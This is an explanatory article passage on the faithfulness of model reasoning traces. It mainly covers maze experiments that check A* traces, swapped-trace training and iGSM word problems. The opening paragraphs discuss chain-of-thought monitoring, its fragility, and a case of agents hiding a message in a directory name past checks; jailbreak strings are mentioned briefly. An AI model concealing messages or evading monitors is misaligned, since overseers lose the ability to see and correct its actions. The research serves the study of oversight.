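Evidence against reading traces as derivations is therefore not automatically evidence against monitoring. Puduppully and colleagues say that monitoring assumes the trace is faithful, or at least reliably correlated with how the model reached its answer, and they accept that monitoring can be useful even when traces are imperfect. They have not measured how well any monitor works. They worry that a relationship found on familiar tasks may not hold on unfamiliar ones. This concern applies to monitors too, because a correlation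 measured in earlier runs may disappear after the tasks or the training change, as happened in Baker's experiment. A developer who relies on a monitor would have to keep measuring its hits and false alarms against known misconduct, which is scarce outside experiments.

Kambhampati and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They think it unwise to depend on traces where safety is critical until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the text corresponds to the computation. They also find it ironic that advocates of monitoring call this connection fragile and plead with companies to preserve it. They want users or third parties to verify the solution itself instead of relying on the trace. This is good advice for a student with a difficult sum, because a checked answer is right whatever the trace contains.

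Verifying answers works less well when the objection is to how the model got them. The agents' flags were correct, and a program that verified them would have passed every one. Kambhampati and colleagues have a reply, since they also discuss verifying decisions, and they treat an agent's tool calls as commitments that outside software can check while the agent is running. Such a check could have blocked connections to Hugging Face. It would have to run somewhere the agents couldn't tamper with it, and it would need rules that define in advance what is forbidden. Most rules would allow an agent to create a directory in a software store, and in this case only the trace, a moment earlier, contained the idea of using the directory's name as a message.

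## How a maze task makes a trace checkable

The checks for large models each compare a trace with one known fact, such as a planted hint or a file that disappeared. To check every step, researchers need a task in which each line of the trace has only one meaning and a program can decide whether the line is right. Valmeekam and colleagues use mazes, training a model to write out the steps of a well-known search algorithm before it gives a route. A program then replays those steps.

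### A* search

The mazes are grids of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell is either free or a wall, and the only moves are up, down, left and right. The model receives the positions of the start, the goal and all the walls. It answers with a plan, which is a route written as a list of cells. A plan is correct if every move goes from one free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last cell is the goal, even if the route isn't the shortest.

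The algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), which dates from 1968. It keeps an *open list* of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and a *closed list* of cells that it has explored. For each cell n, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of moves from n to the goal. The mazes use the Manhattan distance as the estimate:

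h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|

A* gives each cell a score, f, which is the number of moves taken to reach it plus an estimate of the moves left. The estimate is the number of moves the rest of the route would take if there were no walls. A* moves the cell with the smallest f from the open list to the closed list, then adds its free neighbours to the open list unless they are already on one of the lists. It records which cell led to each new one. Once the goal is on the closed list, A* follows these links back to the start to get the route. A* always finds a shortest route under these conditions, because walls can make the real distance longer than the estimate but never shorter, and a single move changes the estimate by only one.

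To turn the search into text, the program prints "create x y cG cH" when it adds a cell to the open list and "close x y cG cH" when it moves one to the closed list. G and H stand for the values of g and h, and the letter c distinguishes costs from coordinates.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, use the same set-up and print the trace for a grid with no obstacles between the start at (18,11) and the goal at (15,12). A* closes the start and creates its four neighbours. The line for (17,11) is "create 17 11 c1 c3", because that cell is one move from the start and three from the goal. The cell (18,12) has the same costs, so both have an f of 1 + 3 = 4. The other two neighbours, (19,11) and (18,10), are five moves from the goal and have an f of 6. A* reaches the goal through cells with an f of 4, so it never closes (19,11) or (18,10). The route it finds is (18,11),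 (17,11), (16,11), (15,11), (15,12).

### Where the method comes from

The format comes from *Beyond A\** (2024), in which Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained models to write A\* traces for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle where a worker pushes boxes onto docks. These models found optimal routes more often than larger models trained on plans alone, even with a tenth of the training data. The researchers then trained one of the Sokoban models further on the shortest of its own successful traces. The resulting model, Searchformer, needed up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program it had first learned from.

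Two months later, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, did something similar with Countdown, the number game that Gandhi later used to study "cognitive behaviours". Their traces came from twelve variants of two simpler methods: breadth-first search, which looks at all the options at one level before going deeper, and depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it goes. The traces included dead ends, and 43% of the traces never reached the target number. A model trained on them still solved about 51% of new problems, compared with about 26% for a model trained only on the best solutions.

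Both groups mainly wanted more correct answers, and they evaluated the traces only in limited ways. In one test, Lehnert and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every token matched the output of A*, and their models did this for more than 90% of the test mazes. This criterion requires a version of A* that always breaks ties the same way. It also counts a correct route with a faulty trace as a failure. In another test, they let the model try each maze 64 times and looked for an optimal plan, regardless of what the trace contained. Gandhi and colleagues counted the errors in each trace and found an average of about two arithmetic mistakes, but they didn't report how many of the solved problems had error-free traces.

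Valmeekam and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that previous work "did not evaluate the traces themselves", because research by Leyan Pan and others, which they mention, checked traces of a procedure for solving logic problems. For mazes, they add a program that checks the trace separately from the plan, so researchers can count how often a correct plan follows an invalid trace.

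### A maze small enough to check by hand

Take a grid three cells wide and two high, with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0). The only way to the goal is through the other row. A* produces this trace:

| Line | Trace | f | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close 0 0 c0 c2 | 2 | A* explores the start |
| 2 | create 0 1 c1 c3 | 4 | It finds the start's only free neighbour |
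| 3 | close 0 1 c1 c3 | 4 | It explores that cell |
| 4 | create 1 1 c2 c2 | 4 | It finds the next cell in the row |
| 5 | close 1 1 c2 c2 | 4 | It explores that cell |
| 6 | create 2 1 c3 c1 | 4 | It finds the cell next to the goal |
| 7 | close 2 1 c3 c1 | 4 | It explores that cell |
| 8 | create 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | It finds the goal |
| 9 | close 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | It closes the goal and stops |

The costs are easy to check. On line 4, for example, (1,1) is two moves from the start, and its Manhattan distance from the goal is |1 − 2| + |1 − 0| = 2. To get the route, one starts at the goal and works backwards. A* created (2,0) just after closing (2,1), created (2,1) just after closing (1,1), and so on. The plan is therefore:

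plan 0 0, plan 0 1, plan 1 1, plan 2 1, plan 2 0

The start has no "create" line here because A* puts it on the open list before the search begins. Lehnert and colleagues print a "create" line for the start, but the example above, from Palod and colleagues, begins with "close".

### Seven ways to fail

The validator reads the trace line by line, updating its own open and closed lists as it goes. It accepts the trace if it can carry out every step until the goal is closed and the plan matches the links in the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues list seven kinds of error, and a single change to the small example can produce each one.

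| Error | Change | Why the trace fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Line 2 becomes "create 0 1 c1" | A number is missing |
| Wall exploration | Line 2 becomes "create 1 0 c1 c1" | (1,0) is a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | Line 2 becomes "create 2 1 c3 c1" | (2,1) is not next to (0,0), the last closed cell |
| Not in open list | Line 3 becomes "close 1 1 c2 c2" | No line has created (1,1) yet |
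| Already closed | Line 5 becomes "close 0 1 c1 c3" | Line 3 already closed (0,1) |
| Goal not reached | Line 9 is missing | The goal is never closed |
| Trace–plan mismatch | "plan 0 1" becomes "plan 1 0" | The trace leads through (0,1), not (1,0) |

Some of the definitions overlap. For example, creating a wall cell also counts as an invalid neighbour under the published definition. The label therefore depends on which check the program makes first, but the trace is invalid either way.

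One mistake can also cause others. If line 2 creates the wall cell instead of (0,1), line 3 fails too, because (0,1) is not on the open list. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore report only the first error in each trace. The exception is the format, which the program checks first for the whole trace, so a garbled last line counts as a parsing error even if line 2 creates a wall cell. A breakdown by error type shows how many traces failed in each way, but not how many mistakes they contained. A trace with one mistake in a thousand lines counts as invalid, just like one that is wrong throughout.

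The mismatch error differs from the other six because every step of the trace may be correct. In the small maze, the altered plan is wrong because it goes through the wall, but in a maze with several routes, an altered plan could be correct. In the example without obstacles, replacing (15,11) with (16,12) gives another route of four moves, (18,11), (17,11), (16,11), (16,12), (15,12). This route is correct, but it isn't the one the trace found.

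### What the validator lets through

None of the seven errors covers a wrong cost. If the program checks only for the errors on the published list, line 2 could be "create 0 1 c8 c9" and the trace would still pass. The list also has no error for leaving out a neighbour, or for closing an open cell when another has a smaller f, although choosing the smallest f distinguishes A* from a less directed search. Valmeekam and colleagues do say that they don't check traces or plans for optimality.

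A valid trace is therefore a legal search that reaches the goal and agrees with the plan, even if A* would have searched differently. Because the check is this lenient, if a model's traces often fail, strict rules about costs or tie-breaking can't be the reason. But the share of valid traces may overstate how closely a model follows A*.

### A model with no hidden past

The steps of the trace are written in the notation of a known algorithm, so they avoid the ambiguity of ordinary language. "Close 1 1 c2 c2" has one meaning, and the algorithm's rules determine whether it is allowed at that point. The researchers also train their models from scratch, which avoids the separate problem of secret training data.

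They use the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, but start with random parameter values instead of its learned ones. They also replace its vocabulary with 944 tokens made for the maze format, which reduces the model from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million. The main training sets each have 500,000 problems with traces and plans. In the run that Palod and colleagues describe, the model trained for 255,000 steps on eight examples at a time, so it went through the set about four times.

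A model trained only on these mazes has never read a forum post or a worked solution, so it must have learned how to use the word "close" from the mazes. A researcher who suspects that the model has memorised a route can search the training set for that route. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote their own version of A* because a little under 1% of the examples used to train the original maze models contained incorrect traces.

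The task doesn't have to use such a terse format. In an additional experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, on traces made of sentences. A typical one begins "Adding Node with coordinates (16,15) in the open list" and then gives the cell's values of g and h. A program can check these traces too, because every sentence follows a template. However, Qwen3-8B's earlier training isn't fully known, and the researchers concede that it may have included maze problems.

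### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

When researchers know the training set, they can also choose how much the test problems differ from it. Valmeekam and colleagues generate mazes with five programs, each of which produces a different kind of layout.

Three of the algorithms make mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two free cells without doubling back. *Wilson's algorithm* builds a maze from random walks, erasing their loops, and is equally likely to produce any loop-free maze. *Kruskal's algorithm* removes random walls between areas that are not yet connected, which tends to produce short connections and dead ends. *Randomised depth-first search* digs a passage until it gets stuck, then backs up and digs elsewhere, so its mazes have long corridors.

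The other two generators make cave-like mazes, with open spaces and several possible routes. The *Drunkard's Walk* starts with solid wall and clears every cell that a random walk passes through. The *Searchformer-style* generator, taken from Lehnert and colleagues, turns a random 30 to 50% of the cells into walls and discards any maze that is unsolvable or too easy.

For a model trained on Wilson mazes, Kruskal mazes are a modest change and caves a large one. This ordering is rough because nobody has measured the distances between the layouts. The researchers also train models on Searchformer-style mazes, for which caves are the familiar case, and this helps to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Both models should do poorly on a layout that is hard in itself, but only one should do poorly on a layout that is merely unfamiliar.

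Palod and colleagues add the grids without obstacles, which are trivially easy but unlike anything in the Wilson training set. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. A question about a medical case has no equally clear measure of difficulty.

### Swapping the traces

A validator can show that a model's trace is wrong, but not whether a correct trace would have helped the model more. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffle the traces among the problems in the training data, but keep each problem paired with its correct plan. For example, problem 1's trace might go to problem 4.

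Suppose another problem uses the same small grid without any walls, with the start at (2,1) and the goal at (1,1). Its trace is:

- close 2 1 c0 c1
- create 1 1 c1 c0
- create 2 0 c1 c2
- close 1 1 c1 c0

After the swap, a training example could consist of the earlier maze with the wall at (1,0), this trace, and the correct plan around the wall. Every line of the trace has the right format, and the costs are right for the maze it came from. But the trace fails on its first line when checked against the earlier maze, because (2,1) isn't the start and so isn't on the open list.

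Shuffling keeps the same collection of traces, with the same lengths and mixture of lines, but breaks the connection between each trace and its problem. The researchers can then compare three models that learned from the same problems and plans, one with correct traces, one with swapped traces, and one with no traces. If traces help because they describe a search of the maze being solved, swapped traces should not help. The researchers also made training sets in which a quarter, half or three-quarters of the traces were swapped.

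The swap also changes what the model can learn from the traces. A model can learn to work out a correct trace from the maze, but it can't predict which unrelated trace will follow a given problem, so it can only learn what traces generally look like. A model trained on swapped traces therefore doesn't have to learn the difficult task of imitating A* line by line, and this could affect how well it learns to write the plan. A difference in accuracy between the two models need not be due to the meaning of the traces alone.

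### Why a valid trace may still be unfaithful

Like any check of validity, this one does not show how the model found the answer. For example, one can also solve a maze without loops by filling in dead ends until only the route is left. A model could do something like this internally and still have learned to write correct "create" and "close" lines, so its traces would pass every check even though its plan came from a different method.

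Valmeekam and colleagues call a mismatch between trace and plan a lack of "faithfulness". They use the word to mean agreement between the two texts, which doesn't show that the model used the trace to write the plan. Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

An experimenter could test the connection by editing a trace before the model writes its plan. In the example without obstacles, A* closes (15,11) before (16,12), but both have an f of 4, so the opposite order is also legal. If (16,12) comes first, A* creates the goal from there, and the plan should go through (16,12) instead of (15,11). The experimenter could give both traces to a model that solves such open grids reliably. If the plan went through (15,11) both times, the model would not be taking its route from the trace, even though both traces are valid.

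## What the maze experiments found

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes, each with 500,000 problems and their correct A* traces. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct plans came after a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of new Searchformer-style mazes, and 81.1% of its correct plans came after a valid trace. Each model was tested on 1,000 mazes, so the first produced about 18 correct plans after a faulty trace and the second about 106.

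The researchers also ran their validator on the older maze models by Lehnert and colleagues, which have 15 million to 175 million parameters. They again found that many correct plans followed invalid traces.

A model trained only on correct traces can get the answer right and still write a search that breaks the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct plan. They require a 100% match between the two, so any correct plan after an invalid trace counts against the link. That standard is right for testing the claim that a model always gets its plan by carrying out the search it writes down, since one exception refutes it. But it is strange to apply it to a predictor, which people normally judge by how often it is right.

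### How closely the trace and the plan go together

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts for the Searchformer-style model over all five kinds of maze, 5,000 problems in total:

| | Plan correct | Plan wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace valid | 1,933 | 53 |
| Trace invalid | 303 | 2,711 |

The plan was correct 97% of the time after a valid trace and 10% of the time after an invalid one, so the validator's verdict on the trace strongly predicted whether the plan was correct.

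Part of this is true by definition. The validator rejects a trace if the plan doesn't match it, and a plan that matches a legal search ending at the goal must itself be a legal route. (By that rule the 53 should be zero, so the two tables behind these counts probably differ slightly in what they count.) Treating the 336 mismatches between trace and plan as valid searches followed by a different plan removes this effect and gives 2,322 legal searches. Between 83% and 96% of these came with a correct plan, depending on how many of the mismatched plans were correct, compared with at most 11% of the other outputs, so the link is still strong.

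This correlation doesn't show that the model took its plan from the trace. An unfamiliar maze might cause errors in both. Also, 31% of this model's outputs contained a parsing error, and an output that breaks down into garbled lines is unlikely to end in a good plan, whatever the trace is for. Still, the phrase "loosely correlated", used in the first version of the paper, is too weak for these numbers.

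### Does a harder maze get a longer trace?

The length of a model's trace, which people often take as a sign of how hard the model had to work, tracked difficulty on familiar mazes but not on unfamiliar ones. The number of operations A* needs is an exact measure of a maze's difficulty, and the length of A*'s own trace is proportional to it. Valmeekam and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the length of the model's trace, which is 1 if both put the problems in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on unfamiliar ones.

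Palod and colleagues also tested their model on grids with no obstacles. The model had learned from Wilson mazes and solved 80% of new ones, but it found a correct plan for only 5 of 100 empty grids. On some of the empty grids, it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. They conclude that the length of the reasoning text depends on how far a problem is from the training data rather than on how much computation it needs, and that the agreement between length and computation on Wilson mazes reflects "approximate recall".

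Valmeekam and colleagues go further, saying that trace length is "largely agnostic" to the complexity of the problem. That can't be right in general, because the correlation on familiar mazes is 0.98. The recall explanation also needs some care, because the test mazes were new and there are far too many Wilson mazes for the model to have memorised the ones it was tested on. It would have to be recalling something like a procedure that works for this kind of maze. A procedure that produces longer traces when the search is longer is adapting to the problem, even if it fails elsewhere.

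The results on empty grids are also less damning than they sound. Empty grids are trivial for A* and for a person, but the model receives each maze as a list of walls, and every list in its training was long, so a maze with no walls is unlike anything it has seen. Once a model is failing to solve a maze, the length of its output mostly reflects how long it took to stop. It would be useful to know the correlation for only the unfamiliar mazes that the model solved, since a figure near zero would be much harder to explain away.

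The results show that a long trace has at least two possible explanations. The problem may need a lot of search, or it may be unlike the training data. A user who sees only the length can't tell which, and the obvious guess, that the problem needs a lot of search, would be wrong for the empty grids.

### Training on traces from other mazes

The most surprising result comes from the swapped traces, where each training maze has its own correct plan but the A* trace of some other maze. After this training the Wilson model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, against 79.9% with correct traces. For the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the gap is much larger on some layouts:

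| Test mazes | Accuracy, correct traces | Valid traces among correct plans | Accuracy, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first search | 19.9% | 85.4% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid. They had the form of A* searches, but they usually started from a cell that wasn't the start of the maze the model was given.

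The difference of 3.4 points on Wilson mazes is about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 problems, so the two kinds of training can fairly be treated as equally good there. The 33-point differences on the last two layouts are too large to explain that way. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the Searchformer-style training from different random starting values. The correct-trace model improved from 56.2% to 64.9% on its own kind of maze, which shows how much chance can affect such results, but the swapped model still beat it with 86.8%. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the retrained models scored 66.3% and 87.8%. Shuffling the traces in a different way also made little difference.

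The appendix table for the repeated run seems to give the second correct-trace model's validity as a share of all test problems, although the heading says it is the share of valid traces among correct plans. All five of the model's validity figures are slightly below its accuracy on the same mazes (42.6% and 43.3% on Wilson mazes, 58.9% and 64.9% on Searchformer-style ones). If the heading were right, validity on Wilson mazes would be 42.6% for this model against 89.0% for the first, which would mean that validity depends heavily on a model's random starting values. Dividing the second model's figures by its accuracy gives between 91% and 98%, a little higher than for the first model.

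The paper's first version, which used only 50,000 training mazes, compared models trained with and without traces. On new Wilson mazes, a model trained on plans alone got 4.0% right, one trained with correct traces got 50.1%, and one trained with traces swapped in from other mazes got 51.6%, so the swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the three models got 0.0%, 2.5% and 26.0% right, respectively.

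This is enough to refute the idea that a model needs valid traces to benefit from training with traces. In a 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Valmeekam and colleagues make a similarly modest claim in one passage, that traces can have a meaning people can interpret but don't have to. It is less clear how general the result is. Puduppully and colleagues tried the same swap on school maths problems and got 81.7% within the range of the training problems but only 16 to 20% beyond it, no better than guessing.

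The result also does not show that correct traces are useless to a model that has learned to write them. The two models may solve the maze by different methods. The correct-trace model could read the route off its own search, while the swapped-trace model works out the route from the list of walls and writes the trace first without using it. The errors are consistent with this explanation. Over all five layouts, the two correct-trace models made parsing errors in 36% and 31% of their outputs, compared with only 10% and 4% for the swapped models. A model with correct traces has to keep track of two lists over thousands of tokens, and if it loses track, the plan may fail too. A model with swapped traces only has to write something that looks like a search, so its advantage may come from the easier task rather than from any benefit of unrelated traces.

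### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues find a U-shaped curve, with lower accuracy for models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces than for models trained on only one kind. If all that mattered were having some trace or other, a mixture should do about as well as either pure set.

The paper's figures for three mixed models, trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes, give a rough idea of why. These figures come from a later round of training than the first version's 50.1% and 51.6%, so the two sets aren't comparable. A valid trace has to match its plan, so nearly every valid trace comes with a correct plan, and we can estimate how often each model found the route after an invalid trace. With half of the traces swapped, for example, 61.8% of plans were correct, and 81.2% of those, or 50.2% of all outputs, had a valid trace. The remaining correct plans, 11.6% of all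 outputs, followed an invalid trace. Since 49.8% of outputs had an invalid trace, the model found the route in about 23% of those cases.

| Traces swapped in training | Accuracy on Wilson mazes | Valid traces among correct plans | Estimated accuracy after an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% | 84.9% | 22% |
| Half | 61.8% | 81.2% | 23% |
| Three-quarters | 60.0% | 30.3% | 51% |

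When the training traces are mostly correct, the plan usually fails if the trace does, but when they are mostly swapped, the model still finds the route about half the time after a failed trace. This would be expected if the mixed models learn both to take the plan from the trace and to work it out from the walls, with less practice at each. They would also have to recognise which kind of trace they have just written. The estimate can't prove this, because the invalid traces include both searches of another maze and failed searches of the right one, and success rates may differ greatly between the two.

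### What reinforcement learning changes

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained some of the models further with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, sampling 16 outputs for each maze. On the kind of maze it was originally trained on, the Searchformer-style model with correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

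The counts show a smaller decline in valid traces than the second figure suggests. Out of 1,000 mazes, the number of correct plans with a valid trace fell moderately after reinforcement learning, from about 456 to 387. The number with an invalid trace rose from 106 to 504. By the same estimate as for the mixtures, the share of invalid traces followed by a correct plan rose from about 20% to 82%.

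This result is better evidence for the researchers' view than the swapped traces are, because the model had learned only from correct traces beforehand. It could have learned to solve mazes by writing valid searches, but when training rewarded correct plans, it mostly didn't need valid searches to produce them.

On a reading more favourable to the traces, the model could still be using some that the validator rejects. Over all five layouts, parsing errors fell from 31.1% to 21.7% of outputs during this training, but the share whose first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. A model can make that error by leaving out a "create" line and continuing as if it were there. The trace would still contain the route, but the validator would reject it just as it rejects a search of the wrong maze. Checking whether the plan's cells appear in the trace in the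 right order would distinguish the two.

Reinforcement learning didn't lower validity everywhere. For the Wilson model with correct traces, the share of valid traces over all five layouts rose from 42.6% to 47.8%. The mixed models went in both directions on Wilson mazes:

| Traces swapped in training | Accuracy before and after | Valid traces among correct plans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
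| Half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| Three-quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

The model with the worst traces ended up with the best answers. Rewarding correct plans evidently doesn't consistently raise or lower trace validity. It also doesn't always lead a model to produce more of the kind of trace, valid or invalid, that preceded most of its correct plans. The first and last rows fit that pattern, but the Searchformer-style model's share of valid traces fell by nearly half even though most of its correct plans had followed valid traces.

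### The same test on a model that can read English

The models so far had been trained only on mazes. In an additional experiment with Qwen3-8B, Valmeekam and colleagues used 50,000 Wilson mazes and traces written as English sentences.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first search | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
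| Plans only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers call these results preliminary and say they suggest that the findings carry over to pre-trained models. Swapped traces did produce large gains over the model with no fine-tuning, as the researchers point out, but they added nothing beyond what plans alone achieved. Plans alone produced equal or larger gains on every layout except the last, where almost nothing worked.

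Correct traces raised accuracy on the mazes built by depth-first search from 78.2% to 99.3%, and all of the correct plans there came with a valid trace. This is the opposite of what happened with the small models. Wilson and Kruskal mazes left hardly any room for improvement, so the results there reveal little about the effect of either kind of trace. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, plans alone did best, and only about a third of the correct plans in the correct-trace condition had a valid trace.

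If Qwen3-8B's earlier training included maze problems, it may only have needed to learn the format of the answer, as the researchers suggest. The experiment then isn't a clean test of what traces contribute, so it isn't evidence for the swapped traces either. In the only layout where accuracy is high and the conditions differ clearly, correct traces gave better results.

### Why would an unrelated trace help?

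One possible explanation is extra computation. The model runs again for each additional token, and later runs can use the activations computed at all the earlier positions. The text itself might not matter, as in the New York University experiment where strings of dots replaced the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a similar effect in large models. The model must answer a maths problem immediately, with no reasoning, but the prompt first either repeats the problem several times or adds *filler tokens*, in this case numbers counting up from 1. Both methods can improve the answers.

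That prompt also describes the numbers as "extra space to process the problem", and this wording alone might affect the results. A control could use the same row of numbers but describe them as a distraction.

Filler lets a model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer chain of them. Within one run, information passes through a fixed number of layers. When a model writes an intermediate result such as "21" and reads it again, that result goes from the last layer back to the first, so the calculation can continue for as many steps as the model has tokens. A row of numbers that is the same for every problem can't carry a result forward in this way, and neither can a trace that has nothing to do with the maze. So if swapped traces work as filler, the model must be either processing the list of walls largely in parallel or leaving the step-by-step part until it writes the plan.

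Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the tokens in a trace are a scaffold that the model fits itself to as it learns the solutions. If so, traces need to be consistent in form but don't need to be correct. This would explain the U-shaped curve, because a mixture of two kinds of trace is less consistent than either kind alone. But a mixture of two methods would also explain the curve, and "scaffold" is vague enough that it is hard to say what result would count against the idea.

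A more definite version is the prompt-augmentation hypothesis, the same group's speculation that training teaches a model to write whatever text makes a correct answer more likely. In symbols, a task T has some additional text PA for which

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

and the model learns a function that supplies this text:

PA = f(T, LLM)

Valmeekam and colleagues point to research on jailbreaks, where strings that mean nothing to a person get a model to ignore its restrictions. Unreadable text can clearly have a strong and specific effect. But the hypothesis doesn't easily explain the results with swapped traces, because the training paired mazes with traces at random and the model couldn't learn which trace suits which maze. It could learn a text that helps with mazes in general, but then f hardly depends on T, and the hypothesis is again close to the scaffold one. The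 inequality also holds for any trace that helps, including a valid derivation that the model follows line by line. It only restates that traces raise accuracy, and the claim that the text needn't be readable doesn't follow from it.

The last possibility is that the model ignores the trace when it writes the plan. A swapped trace contains no information about the current maze, so the model has good reason to learn to ignore it. The trace could still help during training, even if it is of no use afterwards, which could explain why the first version's swapped model solved 51.6% of Wilson mazes when the model trained on plans alone solved 4.0%. A model that starts from random values has to learn which cells are next to each other, such as (17,11) and (18,11). A plan gives it a few dozen examples of neighbouring cells, and a trace from any maze gives it many more, along with practice in calculating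 distances.

This would also explain the results for Qwen3-8B. That model was trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so it could presumably handle coordinates already and had nothing to gain from unrelated searches, which didn't help in that experiment. If swapped traces worked by providing extra computation, they should have helped Qwen3-8B too, at least on the layouts where plans alone left room for improvement. This evidence isn't decisive, because the fine-tuning was short and changed only a small set of added parameters, and a model may need more training than that to make use of filler.

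Experimenters could separate most of these explanations by changing the trace of a trained swapped model just before it writes the plan. They could first substitute a trace that the model wrote for a different maze. If accuracy drops, the original trace was suited to the problem, as the stronger form of the prompt-augmentation hypothesis requires. If accuracy stays the same, they could shorten the trace to a few lines. A drop would then suggest that the longer trace helped by providing extra computation, although the model might also fail because it has never seen so short a trace. To avoid that problem, they could train another model from scratch with traces of varying length, including no trace, and test whether it still needs the long ones.

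## Checkable tasks written in ordinary language

The small maze models were trained without any English text, and their traces used their own notation. School word problems are closer to what people give a reasoning model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that generates such problems and records each correct solution. They used the collection, called iGSM, to argue that small models learn to reason and plan. Puduppully and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of problem and checked every step of their traces. This study tests the maze findings on new material, but the team is not independent because two of its members, Palod and Kambhampati, also worked on the mazes.

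### A word problem with a known solution

The problems consist of sentences such as "The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18." (The ileum is part of the gut.) In the example that Puduppully and colleagues use, the sentences amount to this:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

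The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works it out in a sentence of its own:

| Quantity | Letter | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A | 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

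Here 21 + 18 is 16 because all arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 23. This keeps the numbers small, so a model rarely fails just because a multiplication was too hard.

The generator stores each problem as a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the first is used to calculate the second. For example, arrows lead from Q and w to m. No path of arrows leads from the walruses to the answer, so the correct solution leaves them out. The problem never mentions the totals m and z, and the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are both organs. This problem takes five operations. Among problems that take 15 operations, there are at least 7 billion solution patterns, far too many for a small model to memorise.

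Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the original study's problems "extremely unnatural" in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). The criticism is fair, since the problems ask about things like the ilea in a salt marsh. The traces are made of English words, but a program can check them only because the words follow fixed templates.

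### What the checker compares

The checker reads the trace sentence by sentence and verifies that each letter is defined before it is used, each step uses exactly the inputs in the dependency graph, the arithmetic is correct modulo 23, and the last step defines the quantity in the question.

A step can therefore contain the right number and still be invalid. Suppose the trace calculates the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so the result is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. But the step adds the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense. If the problem gave each manatee one more salivary gland, the same step would produce a wrong answer.

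The checker checks which quantities a step combines but not how it combines them, so a trace can also pass with a wrong answer. In one example, a model calculates the number of bones in an "Anteater Area" that contains geckos, crocodiles and lizards. It multiplies the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The trace passes because the step contains all the right inputs and the arithmetic is correct, but the answer is 22 instead of 20. This kind of mix-up accounts for nearly all the valid traces with wrong answers at 15 and 20 operations.

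### Right answers after invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch, on about 51 million fresh problems with up to 15 operations. They tested each model on 4,096 new problems per level. The "clean" model, which learned only from correct traces, got 100.0% right over the range it was trained on. Beyond that range, both its answers and its traces got worse:

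| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid trace | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of these traces (384) pass every check that doesn't require the problem text. They parse, define every letter they use, and have correct arithmetic. Someone who read one without comparing it with the problem would find nothing wrong. Most of the others don't parse, sometimes because of a slip as small as a capital U where the model had defined a lower-case u. None of the 750 contains an arithmetic error.

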